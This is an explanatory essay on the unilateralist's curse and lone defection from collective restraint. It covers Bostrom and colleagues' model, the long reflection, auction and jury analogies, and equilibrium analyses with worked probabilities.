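# The Unilateralist's Curse and Lone Defection from Collective Restraint

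## Irreversible steps that one actor can take for everyone

Some actions affect everyone but need only one person, firm or government to carry them out. When many actors can take such an action, whether it happens depends on whichever of them is most willing, and if it is irreversible, the others cannot undo it. The *unilateralist's curse* is the tendency of such actions to happen more often than they should, even when every actor wants only what is best for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and bears on practical questions such as when scientists should publish dangerous findings and who may release a modified organism into the wild.

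"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of scientists who, while working on a vaccine, accidentally create a variant of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people build a biological weapon or defend against one. Most of the group think the risk is too great, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In another example, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree.

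An *initiative* is a step that one actor can take and that affects everyone. It is an *irreversible step* when nobody can undo its effects with a reasonable amount of money and effort. The definition includes this qualification because few effects are strictly impossible to reverse. For example, Australians could in principle catch every rabbit descended from the dozen or two that the grazier Thomas Austin imported in 1859. Reversible initiatives cause a milder version of the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people waste resources undoing them, the harm may come before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may get into a wasteful tug-of-war.

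In a *unilateralist situation*, each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative regardless of what the others do. Some good outcomes require everyone's participation, so any one member can prevent them. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays dead. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution.

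*Lone defection* occurs when one actor breaks a restraint that the others keep, whatever the motive. The restraint may be a treaty, a professional custom, or just the fact that nobody has yet taken the step.

### Why one actor breaks ranks

Suppose the aerosols would, on balance, harm the world. The twentieth nation might release them because its government wants the best outcome for everyone but its scientists have underestimated the damage to rainfall on other continents. It might act on different values, accepting the same forecasts as the other nineteen but giving less weight than they do to people who will live a century from now. Or it might act for private gain, knowing that the world will lose but caring only that its own harvests will recover.

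Only a mistaken estimate produces the unilateralist's curse in the strict sense. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, all the actors serve the common good and disagree only about how much an initiative would contribute to it. They overestimate its value as often as they underestimate it, and the initiative goes ahead too often only because the actor with the most favourable estimate can act alone.

Game theorists usually use "defection" to mean seeking private gain. *What counts as defection?* informally defines it as increasing one's own payoff at the expense of the group. Its formal definition requires that the act raise the player's own payoff and lower the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, where the weights express how much each player counts. Defection in this sense is impossible when all players share one payoff, because whatever raises the actor's payoff raises everyone else's by the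 same amount. The well-meaning actors in the model of the curse are in much the same position, since they all want the same thing and one of them is wrong about how to get it. Lone defection, as defined above, is therefore broader than the game theorist's term and includes people who believe they are helping everyone.

Differences in values are harder to classify. If moral questions have correct answers, then a government that gives too little weight to future people has made an error, and one could treat its values as another source of mistaken estimates. If they have no correct answers, the twenty governments are not estimating a single quantity, and it makes little sense to call the dissenter's judgement too high. In either case, better climate models will not change the dissenter's mind.

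Outsiders often cannot tell whether an actor is pursuing its own interest or its honest view of the common good, and the actor may not know either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some Security Council vetoes reflect national interests and others an honest difference about the common good, but governments commonly defend both kinds as serving the common good. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying it would impede peace talks. An observer could take that as a sincere prediction or as an excuse for a veto cast for other reasons.

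One defector can break collective restraint whatever its motive. Nineteen nations can hold back for excellent reasons, and the aerosols will still go up if the twentieth has any reason to release them. Motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Shared evidence may correct a mistake, but it will not move a government that already knows the harm and accepts it. The threat of punishment may stop someone who acts for profit, but it may fail with someone who is sure of saving the world.

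### The long reflection

One of the most ambitious proposals for restraint on irreversible steps is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, puts off irreversible choices until it has thought them through. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources), described it in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He starts from past moral errors. Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy, also ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks it extremely likely that common sense today contains mistakes as bad, and a civilisation that spread to other stars before correcting them would take them along. He proposed that humanity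 first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then work out what is of value, with perhaps ten billion people debating the matter for ten thousand years. He also hoped that people who disagree about the ideal future could agree on this as the next stage, since it commits none of them to another's ideal.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, built a larger plan around the idea. The post *What is existential security?* describes its three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of catastrophe to its long-term future is low and stays low. It then goes through the long reflection, and only then sets about achieving its potential.

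Proposals for the length of the long reflection vary enormously. In passages that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* and in later comments there, Ord guesses centuries or more, while MacAskill at one point speaks of perhaps a million years. Ord does not want ordinary life to stop during this period, which he compares to the Renaissance, with progress continuing in most fields. He does not ask humanity to settle every question before it moves, only to be confident enough of the broad shape of its aim before each bold step that could fix part of its future for good.

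Settling other stars is the standard example of an irreversible step that one actor can take for everyone. Because nothing travels faster than light and the universe is expanding, a fast enough expedition to another galaxy can eventually pass beyond the reach of anyone who wants to call it back. Self-replicating machines make the problem worse. An actor with modest resources could launch a small probe that builds copies of itself from the matter it finds, until an entire star system serves the sender's purposes. A later expedition might be unable to dislodge the machines.

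Fixing values permanently is a less visible step, and it does not require leaving the earth. A ruler could entrench a doctrine so firmly that no later generation could revise it. In a second interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill gives the example of people instructing the AI systems that run their economy to work out what is right and then do it. He has some sympathy with the view that moral questions have true answers, but he calls this plan reckless because it would close off the options that the reflection is meant to preserve.

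One actor could end the long reflection by launching self-replicating probes, which would settle part of the question that everyone else was still debating. Stocker (2021), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that someone would have good selfish reasons to do this. If being first to explore the galaxy brings a large enough reward, breaking the reflection is rational for whoever can get there first, much as it may have been rational for the Allies to build nuclear weapons to deny them to the Axis. The more likely a breach seems, the less anyone gains by waiting and the more attractive it becomes to move first, which makes a breach seem even more likely. Stocker concludes that if everyone knew this, they would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

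Zero seems too strong, because the conclusion requires at least one capable actor who expects to gain and others who cannot catch or stop that actor. But the incentive to act first is real, even though humanity as a whole would lose little by waiting. Ord estimates that delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies a year, or about two parts in a million over ten thousand years. An actor who fears a rival's launch could lose far more by waiting, since a rival who moves first might take most of what is left. The reflection could also end for reasons other than private gain. A group might sincerely conclude after two centuries that it had found the answer and that further delay was a waste, or it might hold values that no argument would change.

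Restraint is harder to maintain over a longer period. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a one in ten thousand chance that somebody takes an irreversible step. The chance of at least one such step is about 3 per cent over three centuries and about 63 per cent over ten thousand years. Ord's shorter version of the reflection could therefore survive a level of risk that would probably end MacAskill's longer one.

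### Closing options in order to keep them open

In 2020, a commenter on MichaelA's post asked how anyone could prevent the breach, adding that a totalitarian world government could do it but was presumably not what the proposal's supporters had in mind. MichaelA replied that the reflection requires a halt only to steps that might prove to be major, irreversible mistakes, and conceded that probably nobody had a detailed answer. Even an authority that forbade only the launch of self-replicating probes would have to know what every capable group was building and be able to stop it, everywhere and for centuries.

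The reflection exists to keep humanity's options open, but the power to enforce it might close them. An authority strong enough to restrain every possible defector would be hard to remove, yet who should govern humanity, and with what powers, is one of the largest questions the reflection is meant to consider. Stocker argues that ending the danger of nuclear war might already require a world government or a single dominant power, so some of the decisive choices would come before the reflection began. In his later book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests that the restrictions might have to include international rules that stop any single country from becoming too populous, so that no one culture could conquer the others. The critical essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes this passage.

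Ord acknowledges the tension but treats it as a matter of degree. In the notes that MichaelA reproduces, he accepts that a commitment to avoid catastrophe is itself a kind of lock-in, but argues that a few fixed constraints can prevent far larger ones. He would also let later generations overturn the commitment with great difficulty, as they can amend a constitution. This reasonably answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does less to address the practical worry, because a high bar to change protects a bad authority as well as a good one. And if the reflection could end only with nearly universal consent, a few holdouts could prolong it indefinitely by refusing, like the giantess.

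Enforcement may even provoke the defection it is meant to prevent. People who fear the authority will become oppressive have a motive to escape it early, and others who fear it is too lax may decide to disarm a suspect group on their own.

### Expected value, random error and the normal distribution

Reasoning about how often restraint fails requires a few ideas from probability. The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill explains it with a beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. If the pleasure of the beer has a value of +1 and death a value of −1,000, the expected value of drinking is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −9, so it is better not to drink. This holds as long as death is more than 99 times as bad as the beer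 is good.

People considering an initiative rarely know the probabilities or the values so exactly. They have an *estimate with random error*, which is the true value plus a mistake in either direction. Bostrom and colleagues write the true value as V\* and the error as d, so each actor acts on V\* + d. They assume that the errors are independent, meaning that one actor's mistake gives no clue to another's. They also admit that the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number that is easy to compare with others, so the model is a simplification in that respect.

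They model the errors with a *normal distribution*, a bell-shaped curve on which small errors are common, large ones are rare, and overestimates are as likely as underestimates. The *standard deviation* measures the curve's width, and so how far estimates typically stray from the true value. About 68 per cent of errors lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95 per cent within two, so roughly 16 per cent are overestimates by more than one standard deviation and about 2 per cent by more than two.

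In the aerosol example, suppose the programme's true value is −1 and the standard deviation of each nation's error is 1. A nation will wrongly judge the programme beneficial if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. If the true value is −2, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. If the true value is −1 but the nations know less, so that the standard deviation is 2, it rises to about 31 per cent. The probability depends on the size of the harm relative to the usual size of the error, so honest mistakes are most likely over initiatives that are only mildly harmful or that nobody understands well. These figures are for a single nation, and the chance that at least one of twenty will make the mistake is a good deal higher.

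## How the unilateralist's curse works

Each nation has about a 16 per cent chance of overestimating the value of a mildly harmful aerosol programme by more than one standard deviation, in which case it will release the aerosols. When twenty nations judge the programme separately, one such mistake is enough to release them. Bostrom and colleagues give a formula for the combined risk.

### From one actor's mistake to the group's

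In a model of the unilateralist's curse, N actors each estimate the value of the same initiative. Each estimate is the true value, V\*, plus an independent random error, d. The true value is the same whoever undertakes the initiative. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, and the initiative happens if at least one actor goes ahead.

Suppose V\* is negative, so the initiative does harm. An actor will favour it only if the error d is larger than −V\*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. The probability that an actor wrongly favours the initiative is then

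p = 1 − F(−V\*)

The group avoids the harm only if every actor holds back. Each does so with probability F(−V\*), and because the errors are independent, the probability that all N hold back is F(−V\*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability that at least one goes ahead is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues plot the results as curves. Calculating the formula directly, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, gives these probabilities that a harmful initiative goes ahead:

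| True value V\* | 1 actor | 2 actors | 4 actors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 52.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 49.9% | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 36.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

If the aerosols have a value of −1, each nation is right about 84 per cent of the time, yet at least one of the twenty will almost certainly release them. Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability of release passes 50 per cent at four actors. By this calculation it is just under 50 per cent at four and passes it at five, but this doesn't affect their argument. Unless errors are always too small for anyone to mistake the initiative for a good one, each added actor raises the probability, which approaches certainty.

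In the original example, nineteen nations decide against the aerosols and one decides for them. That split would be unusual if the true value were −1, because on average about three of the twenty nations would favour the programme. It is most likely if the true value is about −1.6, which gives each nation a one in twenty chance of wrongly favouring the programme. So if the nations' errors are independent, the fewer nations that favour a programme, the worse it probably is.

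The curse does the most damage when an initiative is moderately harmful. Nearly harmless initiatives almost always go ahead but do little damage, while disastrous ones rarely find a supporter. An earlier draft of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the expected result as the initiative's true value, V\*, multiplied by the probability that somebody acts. For twenty nations, the expected loss is greatest when the true value is about −1.4. It is then about 1.14, ten times what it would be if one nation decided for everyone.

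P can be calculated from p even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organisations that campaign to protect AI systems that might be conscious. Each has a 90 per cent chance of judging a difficult initiative correctly, and any of them could turn the subject into a partisan dispute. If the initiative would be a mistake, the chance that all ten avoid it is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

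### Mistakes without selfishness or bias

The model leaves out selfishness, but selfish actors can make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues note in the draft that a selfish actor can harm the common good by pursuing a real private gain at others' expense, or by overestimating its own gain and harming itself as well.

The curse can arise even when no member of the group tends toward optimism. Only the group as a whole is biased toward acting, because one member's overestimate can cause the initiative and another's underestimate cannot cancel it. If eight nations think the aerosols are much worse than they are, their caution does not stop a ninth that thinks they are beneficial.

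Shared optimism adds a separate problem, which would affect even a single decision-maker. Shared pessimism can offset the curse, but it has to be strong. If all twenty nations' estimates of the aerosols' value were biased downward by one standard deviation, the chance of a release would fall from 96.8 to 36.9 per cent, still more than twice the chance that a single unbiased nation would release them.

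The curse depends on the group's highest estimate, whereas most familiar claims about the wisdom of groups concern the average or the majority. The best known of these is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single member, and it becomes more reliable as the group grows. Later work showed that the members need only be better than chance on average, and that the theorem can still hold when their votes are somewhat correlated.

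The model meets the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, since an actor with symmetrical errors is always more likely than not to be right about whether an initiative is good. With five nations and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly favour the aerosols about 3 per cent of the time, but at least one nation would do so 57.8 per cent of the time. Adding nations makes the majority more reliable and the most favourable estimate less reliable. On average, the highest of five estimates is 1.16 standard deviations above the truth, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it.

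The model assumes that any action causes the full harm, which suits irreversible actions. If other nations could undo the aerosol programme, a release would be just as likely but the loss would be smaller. Suppose the loss from a reversed release were 0.2, including the damage done before the reversal. The expected loss with twenty nations would drop from 0.97 to about 0.19. That is still higher than the 0.03 expected if one nation decided alone under the same assumption.

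### The winner's curse in auctions

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as a moral analogue of the *winner's curse* from auction theory. Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill in one field. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but each company's geologists give a different estimate. The company with the highest estimate usually bids the most and wins. Since the highest of several honest estimates is probably too high, the winner tends to pay more than the field is worth, and the problem gets worse with more bidders.

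Laboratory auctions show the effect. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) cites experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin (1986) in which winners lost about $1.68 on average with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. It also reports auctions among language models in which winners lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, so non-human bidders can make the same mistake.

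An auction winner who overpays has misjudged the field's value to the company, while the unilateralist has misjudged an initiative's value to everyone. This makes the unilateralist's mistake harder to learn from. A company that overbids loses its own money and has a reason to bid lower next time. When a nation releases aerosols, most of the damage falls on other countries, and if the release is irreversible, the nation gets no second attempt.

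### When one actor can block

The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any one actor can stop an initiative that needs everyone's consent. Suppose a resolution before the Security Council would benefit the world, with a true value of +1, and each of the five permanent members vetoes it if its own estimate is below zero. Each member will wrongly veto the resolution 15.9 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one does so is 57.8 per cent, even if all five care only about the common good. In the Council's early years the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. More recently the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. National interests probably explain many of these vetoes, but the calculation shows that honest disagreement alone could produce many.

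Hel agreed to release Baldr only if everything in the world wept for him, a condition that was harder to meet than it sounds. Even if only a thousand mourners had been needed, and each had been 99.9 per cent likely to weep, the chance that all of them wept would have been about 37 per cent.

Economists have reached the same result in the theory of negotiation. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) analyses a proposer who needs several parties to accept a project. The proposer only has to persuade the party least inclined to accept, because any evidence that persuades that party will also persuade the others. A project that needs unanimous consent therefore depends on the lowest estimate of its value, whereas the highest estimate is decisive when any party can act alone.

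Giving everyone a veto prevents some bad initiatives but also blocks some good ones. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked this out for two decision-makers in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), three decades before Bostrom and colleagues published their paper. Suppose each person approves a project with probability p. The project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) if either person can approve it, and p² if both must. With the numbers used above, a harmful project gets through 29.2 per cent of the time with one approval required and 2.5 per cent with two. A beneficial project gets through 97.5 per cent of the time with one and 70.8 per cent with two. If good projects do as much good as bad ones do harm, requiring one approval works better when more than half of projects are good, and requiring two works better when fewer than half are.

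*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives another, intermediate example, in which any two campaigners can start a campaign together. If ten campaigners are each 90 per cent reliable and the campaign would be harmful, the chance that at least two mistakenly support it is about 26 per cent, compared with 65 per cent when one is enough.

A 1994 bargaining experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman shows that people can err in both directions for the same reason. Buyers bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. The seller accepted any bid above that value, so a buyer could infer from an acceptance that the object was worth less than the bid. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that under terms where ignoring this information should lead to overbidding, buyers bid 3.78 on average, although the best bid was about 3.00. Under terms where it should lead to underbidding,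 they bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. When ignoring the information made no difference, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the best bid of 2.00. Holt and Sherman called the underbidding the *loser's curse*. Buyers who underbid miss good purchases, much as a committee whose members each hold a veto misses good initiatives.

### When the initiative is good

The curse does no harm when the true value is positive. A good initiative fails only if every actor underestimates it enough to reject it, so the power to act alone protects the group from excessive caution. Unanimous rejection becomes very unlikely as the group grows. With a true value of only +0.1, a single actor would wrongly reject the initiative 46 per cent of the time, but five actors would all reject it about 2 per cent of the time.

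Independent action helps in some tasks even when most attempts fail. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) describes a group searching for a target hidden in one of several boxes, where each searcher has a clue that is correct with probability p. If all N searchers follow their own clues, the group finds the target with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is also the formula for the curse. If they pool their clues and all open the box that most of them favour, they do no better and usually do worse, because they cover fewer boxes. Each additional searcher who defers to the group lowers its chances further. Unlike in the aerosol case, a wrong choice harms nobody.

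Armstrong (2016) makes a similar point about business in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. Most new companies fail, so the curse is a fair warning to a founder that the majority who think the idea worthless are probably right. Society still gains when many founders try, because the failures do it little harm and the successes benefit everyone.

Actors seldom know in advance whether an initiative is good, so the result of letting each of them act freely depends on the mix of good and bad initiatives. Suppose half are worth +1 and half are worth −1. If one nation decides for everyone on its own estimate, the average gain is 0.34 per initiative. If any of twenty nations can act, nearly all the good initiatives happen but so do nearly all the bad ones, and the average gain falls to about 0.02. Letting any of the twenty act is better than leaving the choice to one only if more than about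 84 per cent of the initiatives are good. That threshold is higher if bad initiatives do much more harm than good ones do good, as may be true with dangerous pathogens.

### How far the assumptions hold

In the model, every actor is estimating the same quantity. Auction theorists similarly distinguish goods that have one value for all bidders from goods that each bidder values differently. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) explains that a bidder who learns another's estimate will revise her own if the value is common to both, but not if it is private. The same test works for initiatives. A government that wants the best outcome for the world should change its forecast on learning that nineteen others expect droughts, but a government that cares only about its own harvests has no reason to.

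Nations with different values may disagree even when their forecasts are perfect, and honest mistakes add to the danger. If the values they place on the aerosols are spread around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have the same spread, each nation has a 24 per cent chance of favouring the aerosols, and the chance that at least one does is 99.6 per cent. Different values also make it harder to say that the initiative happens too often, because there may be no outcome that is best for everyone, and somebody has to decide how to weigh one nation's gain against the others' losses.

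The model's assumption that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it is also doubtful. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that unreliable actors are more likely both to favour a bad initiative and to carry it out badly. People who tolerate more risk than their peers are also more likely to act alone. The model therefore understates the harm when actors differ greatly in competence.

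If the actors' errors are not independent, the effective number of actors is smaller. If twenty nations all relied on one climate model and trusted it completely, either all of them would make the same mistake or none would, so the chance of a release would be 15.9 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues also treat the decisions as simultaneous, or at least as made without learning from what others had done. When nations decide one after another and can see each other's decisions, each refusal is evidence against acting. If the aerosols were neutral, with a true value of zero, each of nineteen nations would have an even chance of favouring them, and all nineteen would decline only about once in 524,000 cases. A twentieth nation that knew the others had carefully considered and rejected the programme should conclude that its own estimate is almost certainly too high.

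In practice, an actor usually sees only that nobody has acted. The others may never have considered the initiative, may lack the money, or may be waiting for someone else to go first. Even when everyone has considered it, a refusal shows only that an estimate fell below zero, not how far below. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) analyses a group whose members repeatedly receive private information and observe one another's past actions but cannot share the information itself. Much of what each member knows never reaches the others. With normally distributed information, a group of any size eventually makes more mistakes than four people who told each other everything.

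Repeated decisions can also make the curse worse, because an actor that refuses can reconsider later, while an irreversible step is final. Suppose a single nation reviewed the aerosol programme once a year, each time with new advisers whose errors were independent of their predecessors'. Its chance of approving the programme at least once in five years would be 57.8 per cent, the same as for five nations deciding once.

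Actors often don't know how large their group is. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to start it, which made an enormously powerful bomb possible. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but he did not know how many. The formula applies whether or not the actors know the group's size, but anyone who wants to correct for the curse has to guess it. The group is also rarely a random sample. A nation that thought geoengineering a bad idea years ago may never have developed the equipment. The nations able to release aerosols are then mostly those that already favored the idea, so their chance of error is higher than it would be for nations chosen at random.

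Few actors are completely free to act alone. Armstrong thinks one city is very unlikely to begin a geoengineering project over the rest of the world's objections, because governments deal with such matters in long negotiations, where they also share information and estimates. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it on to the next stage, since many later tests exist to catch the dangers. According to Armstrong, the curse matters most where such checks are missing or unreliable, as with unregulated new technologies and disasters so rare that people have little experience of them. Rare disasters are also hard to estimate, so actors' judgements about them differ widely and someone is more likely to be badly wrong.

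Finally, the actors in the model act whenever their own estimate is above zero, without considering why nobody else has acted. The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that fully rational actors with a shared goal would not behave this way. Real people behave more like the actors in the model. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than holding back, even though others might have known more. Some held back for fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome, but this fear was usually too weak to prevent participants from acting too often. It reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

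## Whether careful reasoners escape the curse

A more careful actor than those in the basic model would ask when its choice makes a difference. If another nation is going to release the aerosols anyway, this one's decision doesn't matter. Its choice is *decisive*, meaning that it settles the outcome, only if nobody else will act. In that case, the other nineteen nations have probably all judged the programme harmful. A careful nation should therefore ask what it would believe if it knew that it was decisive, and act only if it would still favour the programme. It can do this without talking to the others or seeing what they decide, because its choice changes nothing if one of them acts.

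Auction theorists give bidders similar advice. A company that follows it bids what the oil field would probably be worth if its own geologists' estimate were the highest among the bidders. This bid is usually lower than the geologists' estimate, and the practice is called *bid shading*.

### A higher bar for acting

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this reasoning requires. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so good and bad initiatives are equally common. Each actor's error also has a standard deviation of 1. A single actor deciding for everyone should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. If two actors can each act alone, each should go ahead only if its own estimate is above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1.

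Suppose one of four actors has an estimate of exactly 1, the bar for acting in a group of that size. If it were the only actor, its best guess at the true value would be 0.5, since about half of such a favourable estimate is typically error. Knowing that the other three estimates were all below 1 would lower its best guess to about zero. An actor at the bar should therefore expect acting to do neither good nor harm, and an actor below it should expect to do harm.

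If all four actors use the bar, an initiative with a true value of −1 goes ahead 8.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent if everyone follows their own estimate. But they also miss more good initiatives. One with a true value of +1 fails to happen about 6 per cent of the time, up from less than 0.1 per cent.

These figures assume that all the actors know how values and errors are distributed, that the errors are independent, and that the others are using the same bar. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason this way, because the calculation requires far more computing power than humans have. The last assumption is especially demanding. If the other three ignored the curse, they would hold back only when their estimates were below 0, so their restraint would be stronger evidence of harm and the fourth actor should set its own bar well above 1. Even if the fourth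 actor never acted, at least one of the other three would still go ahead with the −1 initiative about 40 per cent of the time.

### Why following one's own judgement is unstable

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* analyses a simpler model, using 1998 results on jury voting by the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Any scientist in a group can publish a risky paper. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and publishing a bad paper is as harmful as suppressing a good one. Each scientist has a private signal about whether the paper is good, and the scientists cannot communicate. The post's example has 15 scientists, and each signal has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

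Suppose that all 15 follow their signals. A scientist with a good signal is decisive only if the other 14 stay silent, which means that they all had bad signals. One of those cancels the good signal, and each of the other 13 divides the odds that the paper is good by three, so the chance that it is good is about one in 1.6 million. The scientist should stay silent, so following one's own signal is not an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no actor could do better by changing only its own.

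Bostrom and colleagues are wary of assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. A scientist might start out 99.9 per cent sure that the paper was good and then receive a good signal. After learning that 14 equally reliable colleagues had received bad signals, she would put the chance that it was good at only about one in 1,600.

Having everyone stay silent isn't stable either. If the others stay silent whatever their signals, their silence gives no evidence about the paper. A scientist with a good signal can then be 75 per cent confident that the paper is good, and should publish.

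The post finds an equilibrium between these two extremes, in which scientists with bad signals stay silent and those with good signals publish some of the time. Let a be the probability that a scientist with a good signal publishes, p the accuracy of the signals and n the number of scientists. A scientist with a good signal has no reason to prefer either choice when

p(1 − pa)^(n−1) = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)a)^(n−1)

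The left side is proportional to the probability that the paper is good, the scientist has a good signal and everybody else stays silent. The right side is the same for a bad paper. With 15 scientists and 75 per cent accuracy, a is about 14.5 per cent. At that rate, the silence of the other 14 lowers the scientist's confidence from 75 to 50 per cent. Real scientists would not need to randomise. If some good signals were slightly stronger than others, they could publish only on the strongest 15 per cent, with much the same effect.

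Four ways of deciding give these results for the same 15 scientists and the same evidence:

| How the group decides | Publishes a bad paper | Suppresses a good paper | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own signal | 98.7% | under 0.1% | 49.3% |
| Each plays the randomised equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One scientist decides for everyone | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A majority vote decides | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

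Careful reasoning more than halves the chance of publishing a bad paper. As the group grows, that chance levels off at about 42 per cent instead of approaching certainty, and the chance of suppressing a good paper levels off at about 19 per cent. With signals that are 90 per cent accurate, the figures are about 24 and 8 per cent.

Yet 15 careful scientists who can't communicate make more mistakes than one of them would alone. The model in the post has several equilibria, including one in which a single named scientist decides, but a group that can't communicate has no obvious way to choose that person. A majority vote does much better than any of these arrangements because it uses all 15 signals.

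The equilibrium also depends on nearly everyone taking part. If 13 of the 15 scientists never publish and two simply follow their signals, the chance of publishing a bad paper is about 44 per cent, slightly higher than when all 15 are careful.

How often the scientists make each error depends on how much harm each error does. If publishing a bad paper does about 2.3 times as much harm as suppressing a good one, the 15 scientists publish a bad paper only 12 per cent of the time but suppress a good one 67 per cent of the time. When suppressing a good paper does more harm, caution may be unwarranted. Suppose three scientists have signals that are 60 per cent accurate, and suppressing a good paper does nine times as much harm as publishing a bad one. A scientist with a good signal who knew that both colleagues had bad signals would still put the chance that the paper is good at 40 per cent, far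 above the 10 per cent needed to justify publishing.

The results for the scientists look much worse than those of Bostrom and colleagues, who found that actors using the optimal bar did nearly as well on average as actors who could communicate. This is probably because every good signal in the scientists' model is equally weak, so nobody can have evidence strong enough to outweigh the silence of 14 colleagues. When estimates vary in strength, an actor with unusually strong evidence can act on it while the rest hold back.

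### Agreement between rational people

If the scientists could talk, careful reasoning might bring them to the same view. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about people who start with the same *prior* beliefs, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, and who revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. If their current estimates are *common knowledge*, meaning that each person knows the others' estimates, knows that the others know this, and so on, then the estimates must be identical. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this would remove the curse, because no actor would be more optimistic than the rest.

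The conditions are hard to meet. People often start with different beliefs, and making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge can be as difficult as sharing all the evidence, especially when some of the actors don't know who the others are.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a group has used what its members know. Suppose two scientists each see the result of a different coin toss, and the paper is good if the two results match and bad otherwise. Each puts the chance that it is good at 50 per cent and knows that the other does too. They agree, but they would know the answer for certain if they told each other what they had seen. Aumann's theorem rules out lasting disagreement about the estimates, but the shared estimate can still be poor.

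### How people reason when they might be decisive

Juries closely parallel the unilateralist situation. If a conviction must be unanimous, any one juror can acquit the defendant, so a vote to acquit corresponds to taking the initiative and a guilty vote to holding back. A juror's vote matters only when all the others vote guilty, which suggests that they have seen evidence of guilt. Feddersen and Pesendorfer concluded that some jurors should therefore vote guilty even when their own evidence points to innocence. By the formula above, with signals that are 75 per cent accurate, about 30 per cent of such jurors should do so in a jury of three and about 64 per cent in a jury of six. Feddersen argues in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that the unanimity rule may as a result convict more innocent people, and acquit more guilty ones, than a simple majority would.

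Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested the prediction in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether members could discuss the case before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own evidence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well than it predicted individual votes.

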